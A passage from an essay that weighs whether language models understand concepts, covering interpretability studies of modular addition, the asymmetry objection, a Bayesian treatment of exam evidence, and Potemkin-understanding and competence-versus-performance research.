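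One reason to expect convergence is that a model that has to do many tasks has fewer possible solutions than a model that has to do one. Another is that training favours simple solutions, as the penalty on large weights did for Nanda and colleagues. The arithmetic studies provide some support. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The model received numbers as pictures, and it too learned to add by combining waves using trigonometric identities. It uses attention, as the transformers do, but the transformers received each number as an arbitrary symbol.

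A practical test could safely require one mechanism if every trainable network converged on it, but the evidence falls well short of showing that they do. Zhong and colleagues found that most of their successful one-layer networks did not arrange the numbers in circles. McCracken and colleagues studied many designs but acknowledge that they did not examine the many groups between modular addition and permutations. The language models, which learned addition along with everything else, do not obviously use the same procedure as the small networks.

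Models can also converge on a representation without converging on what they do with it. The Clock and the Pizza both start by placing numbers on a circle. A comparison like the one Huh and colleagues made, applied to those circles, would rate the two networks as similar, even if Zhong and colleagues are right that one then rotates and the other averages. A criterion that requires a certain representation can therefore withstand the multiple realizability objection where one that requires a certain algorithm does not.

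### Same or different at what level?

The table shows how the verdict on the networks with and without normal attention changes with the level of description.

| Level of description | Point of comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | The answer to each pair | Same, once both networks have learned to add |
| Overall strategy | Use several circles to narrow down the answer | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
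| Algorithm | Add angles or average points | Different according to Zhong and colleagues, same according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Weights | The strength of each connection | Different, even between two training runs of one design |

Only the third row contains a factual dispute, which further experiments could settle, but no experiment could tell us which row to use when we ask whether the networks add "in the same way". Even the account in the third row leaves out some detail. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the Pizza's doubling step by running every possible input and recording the outputs, without finding out how the units do the doubling. Two Pizza networks could in principle double their angles in different ways.

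An objector can therefore always find different mechanisms by describing networks in more detail, and a defender of universality can always find a shared one by describing them in less detail. Neither finding shows much without a reason for choosing that level of detail. Described in little enough detail, every method in this section, including the bag of heuristics, combines partial clues to narrow down the answer, but that description also fits a detective's work. Shapiro calls this sort of generalization numbingly dull, since it doesn't help us predict which sums a system will get wrong.

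For a criterion of understanding, we can choose the level of description by asking which differences affect how far an ability extends. Whether a network memorizes pairs or uses circles affects this a great deal, as does whether it has one Pizza circle or three. Whether it rotates or averages does not, once it has enough circles and the modulus is odd. A criterion should therefore separate the memorizing network from the rotating and averaging networks and treat the latter two alike, even if Zhong and colleagues are right that they use different algorithms.

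## Why are people credited with understanding without a look at their brains?

Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network to find out whether it adds numbers or has memorized the sums. A teacher, by contrast, reads a pupil's answers about levers, perhaps asks another question or two, and concludes that the pupil understands levers, without knowing anything about the nerve cells that produced the answers. People who raise the asymmetry objection think machines should be judged the same way.

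### Two forms of the objection

The fairness form of the objection rests on the principle that similar behaviour should be judged similarly. If Ruth and a language model answer questions about levers equally well, and we say that Ruth understands levers, we should say the same of the model.

The sceptical form of the objection is an argument against the idea that understanding requires a particular mechanism. People have known for thousands of years that other people understood levers. If understanding levers required some mechanism M in the head, nobody could have known this until neuroscientists found M, which they have yet to do. So understanding levers cannot require M.

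In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing responded to a brain surgeon's claim that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. On this view, Turing replied, you could be sure that a machine or a person thinks only by being that machine or person. Each of us could then insist that nobody else thinks. Instead of arguing about it, he wrote, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

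We may have good reasons for crediting other people with understanding, and if so, we have to ask whether the same reasons apply to machines. The word "polite" suggests instead that we credit people out of good manners. If we did, it would be arbitrary to deny machines the same courtesy.

Philosophers have long discussed such reasons as part of the problem of other minds. Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, distinguish several versions of this problem. They write about consciousness, in the sense of having experiences, but their distinctions are also useful for discussing understanding. A sceptic asks how I can rule out that mine is the only mind. Someone who accepts that other people have minds can still ask what justifies this belief, or whether anything could justify a similar belief about a new kind of thing. Hardly anyone in the debate over language models doubts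 that other people understand, so the sceptic's question matters less here than the other two.

### What people knew before neuroscience

The sceptical form of the objection depends on confusing what must be true of someone who understands with what an observer must know about her. Long before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, people could tell that two buckets from the same well held the same liquid. Being H₂O already made it water, although nobody knew this.

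Similarly, if understanding levers requires M, Ruth's teacher needs a reason to believe that Ruth has M but doesn't need to know what M is. Suppose the teacher understands levers herself. Ruth is the same kind of creature, learned about levers in much the same way, and gives the same answers, so the teacher can reasonably infer that whatever makes her own understanding possible is present in Ruth too.

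Babic and Wilson quote the two reasons John Stuart Mill gave in 1865 for believing that other people have feelings. Other people have bodies like his, and they behave in ways that he knew feelings caused in his own case. Mill's argument didn't require examining anyone's brain, although neuroscience and evolutionary biology have since found many more similarities between people.

A common complaint is that Mill generalized from a single case, his own. One can also argue that other people's consciousness is the best explanation of what they say and do. This explanation fits what biologists know, and it accounts for other people's reports of experience in the same way as mine. Someone who thinks he alone is conscious needs a separate explanation for everyone else.

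The sceptical form still has some force against very specific requirements. If M were Ruth's procedure of multiplying weight by distance, her teacher could not infer that every pupil with the right answers had it, because Ines gets them by comparing ratios. Yet the teacher is confident that both girls understand levers, which would be hard to justify if understanding depended on one algorithm. Her confidence makes sense if understanding requires only that something in the pupil connect weight with distance.

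### A child, a crow and a language model

Grzankowski uses background similarity to answer the fairness form of the objection. His example is a false-belief test, in which a child has to realize that someone else can be mistaken. The child might see a character put cookies in one cupboard of a model kitchen and leave. Then someone moves the cookies to another cupboard. If the child points to the first cupboard when asked where the character will look, we conclude that the child has worked out what the character believes.

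A child who passes a test of understanding by pointing to the right place might be a skilled mimic, or might be running through a fixed routine as some insects do. We dismiss these possibilities because we know a great deal about her besides where she pointed. Adults pass such tests by thinking, and evolutionary biology and studies of the brain give us reason to believe that a child's brain works in importantly similar ways, so thinking is the best explanation of what she did.

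Grzankowski makes a similar point about a crow that bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle. Experimenters can vary the task to check that the crow is flexible, but a complicated, unintelligent process might be flexible too. We reject the idea that such a process explains the crow's behavior partly, again, because of what we know about its evolution and brain.

This support is missing for language models, which learn from far more text than any person could read and run on silicon. Grzankowski is open to intelligence in other materials, but he objects to the inference that a test good enough for children must be good enough for models. Beckmann and Queloz similarly remark that behaviour which justifies crediting a person with understanding may not justify crediting a model with it.

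A model's training text is a more important difference than its silicon. Because the model runs on silicon, we lack one reason to think it works as we do. The training text gives us a specific alternative explanation of its success, which is that the text already contained the answer or something close to it.

We would treat people the same way in similar circumstances. Suppose a school has two classes, and last year's exam, with solutions, has circulated in only one of them. If the teacher reuses the exam, a good mark in that class is weaker evidence of understanding than a good mark in the other. She might ask the pupils who saw the solutions extra questions, and few people would think it unfair of her to treat equal marks differently.

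### One rule and two verdicts

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a single rule can produce different verdicts on a person and a model. Let *U* be the claim that the person or model understands levers. According to Bayes' rule, the probability of *U* after a pass in an exam is

P(*U* | pass) = P(*U*) × P(pass | *U*) / [P(*U*) × P(pass | *U*) + P(not *U*) × P(pass | not *U*)].

Suppose that nine in ten people who have taken the course understand levers, and that we have no idea whether the model does. A person or model that understands levers would almost certainly pass a test on them. A person who doesn't understand them would probably fail, but a model that doesn't could often pass using material memorized from its training text.

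| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of understanding before the exam | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of passing with understanding | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of passing without understanding | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability of understanding after a pass | 0.99 | 0.54 |

For the person, the rule gives 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.01), or 0.99. For the model, it gives 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.4), or 0.54. The same exam result makes us nearly certain that the person understands but barely changes our estimate for the model.

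Now suppose researchers inspect the model and find a structure that is eight times more likely to be there if the model understands levers than if it doesn't. The probability that the model understands levers rises from 0.54 to 0.90.

We can measure the finding's contribution using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A pass multiplies the person's odds by 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5, but the model's by only 0.95 / 0.8 = 1.1875. The internal finding multiplies the model's odds by a further 8, for a total of 1.1875 × 8 = 9.5. The exam and the inspection together are therefore exactly as strong evidence about the model as the exam alone is about the person. The remaining gap between 0.90 and 0.99 comes from the starting probabilities.

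Examiners could close the gap without inspecting the model. If they wrote questions so unlike anything in the training text that the model had only a 0.1 chance of passing without understanding, a pass would also raise the probability that it understands to 0.90. For people, a pass is weaker evidence if the exam paper has leaked. If pupils who had seen the solutions had a 0.8 chance of passing without understanding, the probability that a pupil who passed understands would be 0.91 instead of 0.99.

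The fairness form of the objection is correct in applying one standard to people and machines. But the standard should be that similar *evidence* leads to similar verdicts, and behaviour is only part of the evidence. The invented numbers don't establish the right verdict on any real model. Much depends on the figure of 0.8, and someone who thinks a particular test is hard to pass without understanding should use a lower number.

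### The mimicry trap

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro argues that sceptics about language models often apply no such standard. He writes about intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, especially new ones. He allows that someone could call a model intelligent in this sense and still deny that it understands.

People can fall into a trap when they are convinced that some kind of being cannot have a certain ability, and the being then does something they would count as evidence of that ability in anyone else. To protect their conviction, they dismiss the performance as imitation, on grounds that no further performance could overcome.

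Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry in her teens. In 1772 printers refused to publish her poems because they did not believe she had written them. By his account, eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her about the classics and signed a statement that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley, but "it could not produce a poet". Gilestro concludes that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. He stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that nothing at issue with language models is comparable to the wrongs of slavery.

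In the calculation, no observation can change the conclusion if the starting probability is zero, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The same happens if every possible observation is treated as equally likely with and without the ability, because the odds then never move. Gilestro has this second case in mind when he discusses critics who say that a model lacks some essence of intelligence but cannot name any difference the essence would make to its behaviour or internal workings.

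He therefore asks sceptics what test would change their minds. They must name it beforehand and accept the result. It has to be a test that someone could run, and passing it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

Mechanism-based criteria can meet these conditions. Beckmann and Queloz name structures that researchers can look for and have sometimes found. Sceptics are most at risk of failing the conditions when their only argument is that a model "only predicts the next word". As Gilestro points out, one could equally say that brains only pass electrical signals along. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also treats this dismissal as a mistake, as it does the opposite view that broad success at tasks proves human-like understanding.

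Loru and colleagues (2025) asked six language models and a group of non-experts to assess the credibility of news sources. In Gilestro's summary, the models agreed with professional raters on 85–97% of the unreliable sources, while the non-experts did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues called the models' output an "illusion of knowledge" because it depended on word associations. Gilestro objects that they criticized the models for their method but treated the non-experts' failure as only a difference in method.

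He is right that the models did better at the task. But a model that has read many comments about which outlets are unreliable might match the raters without being able to assess an outlet that nobody has discussed. A test with new outlets would be a fair way to find out, and people could take it too.

### Who has the burden of proof?

In an earlier version of the paper, Gilestro placed the burden of proof on anyone who denies that a system understands when it shows every functional sign of understanding. He appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need. If a student passes every exam and does well in every practical setting, we don't suppose that she lacks some further, invisible ingredient.

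The later version makes a narrower claim. Researchers have looked inside models and found more than lookup tables, so Gilestro no longer thinks sceptics can flatly deny that models are intelligent without giving evidence. But he accepts agnosticism from people who name the property they are unsure about and say what would settle the matter.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that we have no good reason to say either that a model at 0.54 understands or that it doesn't. The earlier argument is sound if a system has every functional mark of understanding, including success on new cases, but the two sides usually disagree about whether a given model has them all.

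Gilestro imagines that one of today's language models had arrived on an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal structure but no known history. He suspects many people would then think it more likely to be intelligent, though he grants that a model's history is evidence about how it works. A probe that wrote fluent English would have had to learn it from us, so we would soon suspect that it had learned from our exam papers too.

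### When people lose credit

Gilestro observes that when people succeed at a task, we don't ask for proof that they did so for the right reasons. This is true of our first reaction, but people can lose the credit later. If Ruth's teacher discovered that a friend had whispered the answers to Ruth through an earpiece, the teacher would stop crediting her with understanding. She would do the same with Karl if she learned that he had memorized the solutions, even though both students' answers would be the same as before.

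Animals can also lose credit for understanding. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic. Asked for 7 × 2, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. Grzankowski describes how investigators tested Hans with and without blinkers, with and without a crowd, and with different people asking the questions. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was responding to slight movements that people made without realizing it. Many experimenters now hide their faces from the animals they test.

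Hans had a mammal's brain and shared a long evolutionary history with us, but that similarity was not enough to justify crediting him with arithmetic. The investigators discovered his method without examining his brain, by changing the conditions until the two possible methods, calculating and watching, would produce different behaviour. A mechanism can therefore matter to whether we credit someone with understanding, even when all the evidence for it is behavioural.

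People can also credit something with understanding after seeing part of the process behind its behavior. Beckmann and Queloz repeat a story that the researcher Kenneth Li told about Othello-GPT, a network that learned Othello from lists of moves. Two friends play Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which can hear them but cannot see the board, starts calling out moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. The friends assume it is repeating familiar sounds. Then they find two kinds of seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. They rearrange some of the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position.

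The friends were reasonable to doubt that the crow followed the game, even though it had been calling legal moves all along. The seeds gave them a reason to change their minds, just as Hans's dependence on his questioner gave people a reason to change theirs. Our trust that other people understand is also open to revision, but it starts higher and we rarely have reason to revise it.

### "Humans are imperfect reporters too"

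Teachers also learn about a pupil's process by asking how she reached an answer. Language models can also answer this question, but their explanations can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it said it had carried the one in an addition problem. Some defenders of the models reply that people's explanations are unreliable too, so it would be unfair to hold these errors against a machine.

People can be badly wrong about their own reasons. Gilestro describes epilepsy patients treated with surgery that separated their brain hemispheres. When experimenters showed the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere, a patient stood up and began to walk. Asked why, he said he wanted a drink. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not received the word and produced a plausible reason.

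Jessica's May 2026 blog post, *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, calls this defence bad logic. She argues that very different processes can produce equally inaccurate reports, so the shared inaccuracy is no evidence that a model reasons as people do. She adds that words like "reasoning" get their meaning partly from our own experience, in which we can tell real thinking from going through the motions. One reader replied that reasoning may be separable from emotion and subjective experience, and that comparing outputs is reasonable when nobody can fully explain how people reason.

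Jessica's point about inaccurate reports holds whether or not the reader is right about experience. People make mistakes like Haiku's, but that doesn't show that Haiku can add. Jessica's appeal to experience is less convincing for understanding than for thinking in general, because people who feel sure they understand something are often wrong.

### Consciousness is a harder case

Babic and Wilson doubt that anyone will be able to establish that today's AI systems, or their likely successors, are conscious. They accept Mill's argument from behaviour to feelings for people and extend it to some animals, but they think it fails for AI. If Mill had learned that a hidden puppeteer was moving the bodies around him, their behaviour would no longer have been a reason to think they had feelings. Similar behaviour is evidence of feelings only if it plausibly has a similar cause. Language models talk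 like people because developers trained them on human text for that purpose.

Babic and Wilson also reject inference to the best explanation as a reason to attribute consciousness to AI. They argue that a model's training already explains why its output resembles human conversation and sometimes includes claims to be conscious, so the explanation doesn't need consciousness. This use of Occam's razor against AI consciousness is compatible with Gilestro's use of it against people who deny AI intelligence, because the two arguments concern different properties. For Gilestro, intelligence consists of observable abilities, so attributing it to a system that has those abilities assumes nothing further.

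Babic and Wilson also deny that anyone can show these systems are *not* conscious. Each of us has direct access only to our own consciousness, so an outsider would always lack the one piece of evidence that could overrule the rest. A system that lacked all the usual signs might still have experiences.

On the working definition, we aren't missing any comparable evidence about understanding. If Ruth fails a whole series of new lever problems, she has no private evidence of understanding levers that would outweigh that failure. Her teacher may judge her understanding better than she can. The puppeteer argument does apply to understanding, because a model's good answers are weaker evidence if something other than understanding would have produced them. But examiners can test for that alternative with new questions, as the investigators did with Hans. So Babic and Wilson's pessimism about consciousness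 is not a good reason to be pessimistic about understanding.

### Does the reply favour beings like us?

Grzankowski's reply does give beings like us an advantage. We assign them a higher starting probability of understanding, so we need less evidence to be convinced. But this only delays crediting other beings with understanding, because enough evidence can make up for any starting probability above zero.

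Gilestro objects that we don't adjust our judgments to evolutionary distance. The ancestors of octopuses separated from ours more than 600 million years ago, and their nervous systems evolved independently of ours. We still call octopuses intelligent because they solve new problems. This would be hard to explain if similarity to us were our only way to interpret behaviour.

Children's similarity to us helps justify crediting them with understanding because it rules out rival explanations, but there are other ways to rule those out. An octopus has not read instructions for opening jars, so when it opens an unfamiliar one, we have no ready explanation that leaves out intelligence. Similarly, if the physicists among Block's Martians had written about levers before they knew that we existed, they could not have copied the answers from us, and we would have no reason to discount their textbooks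 because their brains were strange. Language models are different because they have been trained on our textbooks and could have copied the answers.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes people from models by their practices and way of life rather than their brains. It uses Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. On this account, speakers understand one another because they share practices and a way of life, which a model does not share even if it produces human language. This may be a good account of conversation between people, where a speaker can make a promise and others can hold her to it. But it would be too narrow as a condition on understanding levers, since a Martian engineer could understand them without taking part in any human practice.

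Internal similarities between models and humans could provide some of the support that Grzankowski finds missing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent evidence that models have developed representations and ways of processing information strikingly like human ones, and concludes that it is too early to dismiss the possibility that they understand. But models mix sophisticated mechanisms with crude ones, as Beckmann and Queloz stress, so finding that a model handles one task as humans do is weak evidence about how it handles another.

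Long experience with a model might also replace similarity. In the calculation, each pass multiplies the model's odds by about 1.19, so thirteen passes would multiply them by about 9.3 and bring the probability to 0.90, as the inspection did. This assumes the exams are independent. A model that passed one published exam because the answers were in its training data would probably pass others for the same reason, so the later passes would add very little.

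Varied new problems would be more informative. If people found over several years that a model that was right about seesaws was also right about crowbars, wheelbarrows and devices nobody had written about, they would have much the same kind of evidence of understanding that they have for their friends and colleagues, and the model would not need a similar brain.

Such experience goes out of date faster with models than with people. Human brains change little from one generation to the next, while developers often replace a model within months and train its successor differently. Experience of ordinary cases can also mislead us about unusual ones. Beckmann and Queloz report that Othello-GPT appears to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb take less computation when few squares remain. Someone who had watched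 it play only openings would not have expected this.

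## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in machines?

An exam on levers may have only ten of the thousands of questions a teacher could ask. Ten are enough partly because a pupil who hasn't seen the paper can't have memorized answers to every possible question. The teacher also knows pupils' usual mistakes. Some believe that only weight matters. Others add weight and distance instead of multiplying them, so to balance a 30 kg child 2 metres from the pivot, they would put a 20 kg child 12 metres from it, because 30 + 2 = 20 + 12. One or two seesaw questions will expose either mistake.

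Mistakes in arithmetic follow patterns too. In 1978 the cognitive scientists John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described children's errors in subtraction as "bugs", faulty rules that a child applies consistently. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 26 for 52 − 38. A teacher who has seen this error in a few problems can predict the child's answers to many more.

Neither assumption is safe for a language model. It was trained on far more exam papers than any pupil has read, and it may misunderstand levers in ways that no pupil does. A test designed around pupils' mistakes could miss those misunderstandings.

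### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of hidden misunderstanding and names it after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

For the concept of a haiku, a poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, let *X* be the set of all relevant strings of text, including possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that gives each string in *X* a 1 for valid or a 0 for invalid. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. It includes the mistaken interpretation that the pattern is 5-8-5, which makes all of a person's haikus wrong in the same way.

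A *keystone set* *S* is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

*S* is chosen so that a person who gets everything in it right must have the right concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets everything in *S* right but its interpretation differs from *f*\*. Each string it gets wrong is a *potemkin*.

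In the paper's main example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when completing a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether the words rhyme, it seemed to recognize that they don't.

Mancoridis and colleagues point out that keystones are valid tests of models if models can have exactly the interpretations that people have. They also write as though keystones were valid *only* in that case, which doesn't follow. Models could misunderstand haikus in many ways that people don't, and the test would still work if each misunderstanding led to a wrong answer to at least one question in *S*. The test fails only if a model can misunderstand the concept and still answer every question in *S* correctly, so the argument depends on finding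 real examples of such misunderstandings.

### Defining a concept and using it

To look for them, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model had to define the concept and then use it in three tasks:

- **Classify:** decide whether an example fits the concept.
- **Generate:** write an example that meets certain constraints.
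- **Edit:** change an example so that it fits the concept, or no longer does.

The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the other tasks when the definition was correct.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
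| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27% | 40% | 40% |

The paper by Mancoridis and colleagues gives an overall rate of 0.55 for classification. A model that guessed would get half of those questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rates to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got just over a quarter of the questions wrong on average, not more than half. The conference proceedings version prints 0.44 instead, but it lists the same rates for the seven models, and those average 0.55.

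A pupil who thinks haikus have 5-8-5 syllables will still recognize his own poems as haikus. To test whether the models were consistent in this way, the researchers had nine of them (the seven above, plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether what it had written was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than guessing on game theory.

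Another test began with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When a model got one right, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. Claude, for instance, correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It gave the right answer, third cousins, but marked it wrong.

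Models also had to grade answers into which they had deliberately put a subtle error. Overall, their grades were wrong 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also accept an answer that it doesn't know is wrong. But some of the 31% may come from slips in calculation or failures to introduce the intended error, neither of which would show that the model had misunderstood the concept.

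### How strong is the evidence?

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticizes *Potemkin Understanding* on the grounds that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, as Karl could with the law of the lever. If people do this often, a correct definition doesn't establish understanding in them either, and a model that can define a haiku but not write one fails in a way people also do.

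Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, but it then did only modestly better on ten more questions. If "understanding" here means getting all ten right, the standard is severe, because someone who gets each question right with 90% probability would meet it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

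The post's author also objects that the researchers never measured how often people fail these tasks. They only identified some model errors that they judged someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. The post's author still takes the results as some evidence that models generalize badly, and doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. Those percentages are partly wrong because the post halves the error rates for all three tasks, when the paper had doubled only the first task's rate.

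Without human results, it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the concepts and how much from the tasks. One game-theory task was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (where no player could do better without another doing worse). Sometimes the table also could not repeat a number. An economics student could understand Pareto optimality well and still get this wrong without scratch paper. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task, though each had at most nine such tasks.

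The questions about psychological biases have a different problem. Models had to say whether people showed biases such as catastrophizing in their Reddit posts, and the correct answer was whatever the majority of three psychologists had said. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the majority 31% of the time. But it wrote a suitable example of every bias it had defined correctly, so some of these disagreements may have been about the posts rather than the biases.

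The best evidence comes from cases like "out" and "soft", where the task is easy and the model answers correctly when asked directly. A pupil who made the same mistake would probably correct it on rereading the poem.

### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the whole benchmark on the leading models of 2026, but several studies have looked for similar gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character in a story knows with questions that require using this information, such as what the character will do. On one set of stories, models scored 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points higher on the first kind of question. On another, the difference was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the second kind. Changing how the models worked on the questions recovered part of the lost accuracy, so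 at least that part of the gap was not due to a lack of ability.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) also found self-contradiction in models of about the same age as those Mancoridis and colleagues tested. Three models each wrote two examples of absurdism and two non-examples. Each was then given a definition of absurdism and labelled all four absurdist.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions that the researchers had altered to make them false. Every model missed the same 69 alterations. The two models that reason before answering both accepted another 78 false definitions that at least one other model rejected. One of these 78, a definition of a backup system, omitted the words "in a primary element", so the backup would start after any failure. The reasoning models sometimes identified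 a problem and then dismissed it, apparently because the term was familiar. People also see what they expect to see in familiar phrases, which is why authors are bad at proofreading their own work.

The gaps may be shrinking. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study of AI agents in the video game Minecraft, found that the most advanced models were rapidly getting better at applying what they knew, and that their larger weakness had become deciding what they needed to find out.

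### Competence and performance

Under the definition of potemkin understanding, a model that misjudges even one string in *X* does not have the interpretation *f*\*, so it doesn't count as understanding the concept. By the same standard, a poet who miscounts a syllable once doesn't understand haikus.

Linguists and psychologists avoid this result by distinguishing competence from performance, as Noam Chomsky did in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour matches a task's standard of success, and *competence* as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while an anxious student may perform badly despite having it.

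When psychologists test people, they watch for two errors: a person may pass without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers testing language models usually worry only about the first. They call the neglected error *auxiliary oversight*, which is the assumption that a model must lack an ability whenever it fails a test of it. Mechanistic chauvinism is the different mistake of discounting a model's successes because it achieved them by unfamiliar means.

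A test may require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. To test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, researchers can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or they can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank (2024) found that the second method often gives better results. The first also requires explicit judgments about grammar, which many fluent speakers find difficult too.

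A model may also fail a test because it has too little opportunity to compute. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as often as researchers choose. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars to hold glow sticks for a craft project, by choosing which of the two was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it switched to "glow sticks", the correct answer. The researchers changed only the amount of computation, much as a teacher might give a pupil pen and paper.

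Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied had formed a general procedure but did not yet do well on unseen pairs, because its memorized answers still interfered.

A lack of computation doesn't explain the potemkin results well. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, while DeepSeek-V3 normally doesn't. R1 did slightly better than V3 at classification, about the same at generation and much worse at editing. But R1 contradicted itself less often, about 2% of the time compared with 6 or 7% for V3. So reasoning at length may make a model more consistent without making it much better at using its concepts.

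### The same instructions for both

Comparisons between people and models can go wrong when only one side gets help. In "The keys that the man by the doors is holding are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the other nouns and verb between them. Nesting more clauses makes such sentences harder. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled difficult examples better than language models did.

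But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen (2023) reran the comparison with a few worked examples in the models' prompts, to match the help people had been given. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any tested on people.

The worked examples may have taught the models a trick, but the training could have taught people the same trick. If such help disqualifies the models' results, it also disqualifies the human results, and the original comparison no longer shows that people are better.

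### Analogies in a strange alphabet

Equal help is harder to define in a dispute about analogies. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles of this kind.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then changed the order of the alphabet. If it begins D, K, A, T, G, then DKA should change to DKG, because G is two places after A. The models did worse on puzzles like this, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The models might have relied on having seen the normal alphabet many times.

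Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the new puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. In their view, the models could identify the analogy but couldn't count the letters. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the printed alphabet, so the task may be easier for them.

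Whether counting is an auxiliary demand depends on how the model solves the ordinary puzzles. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary if the cause of failure lies outside the parts of the system that normally explain its success. If a model represents "two places further on" as a relation and only then looks up the letter, trouble with the lookup is auxiliary. If it has merely learned that E often follows C in such puzzles, its failure with the new alphabet shows a real lack of competence. They conclude that looking inside the model is the most direct way to find out which method it uses.

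A behavioural test can also help. If counting is the only obstacle, a model that receives a numbered list of the letters should do about as well as it does with the normal alphabet. Defenders of a model should be willing to make predictions like this. If they can blame every failure on an auxiliary factor without saying what would remove it, no evidence can count against the model's competence. The sceptics in Gilestro's mimicry trap make the same mistake when they let no evidence count in favour of it.

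### What the ARC scores show

Beckmann and Queloz cite language models' weak results on ARC puzzles as evidence of a limit on what the models understand. Each original puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People solve most of these puzzles without practice.

That evidence is out of date, because leading models now solve most of the original puzzles. A newer series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions, in which the player must discover the rules and the goal.

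A score on such games can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to them. Suppose a model scores 60% with a simple harness and nearly 100% with one that helps it manage information. The games are equally hard both times, which means that many of the failures with the simple harness were not due to a fixed limit of the model. But the higher score may be partly due to the better harness. Software that only keeps notes is like a pupil's scratch paper, but if it also picks out which observations matter, it does some of the work that the games were meant to test.

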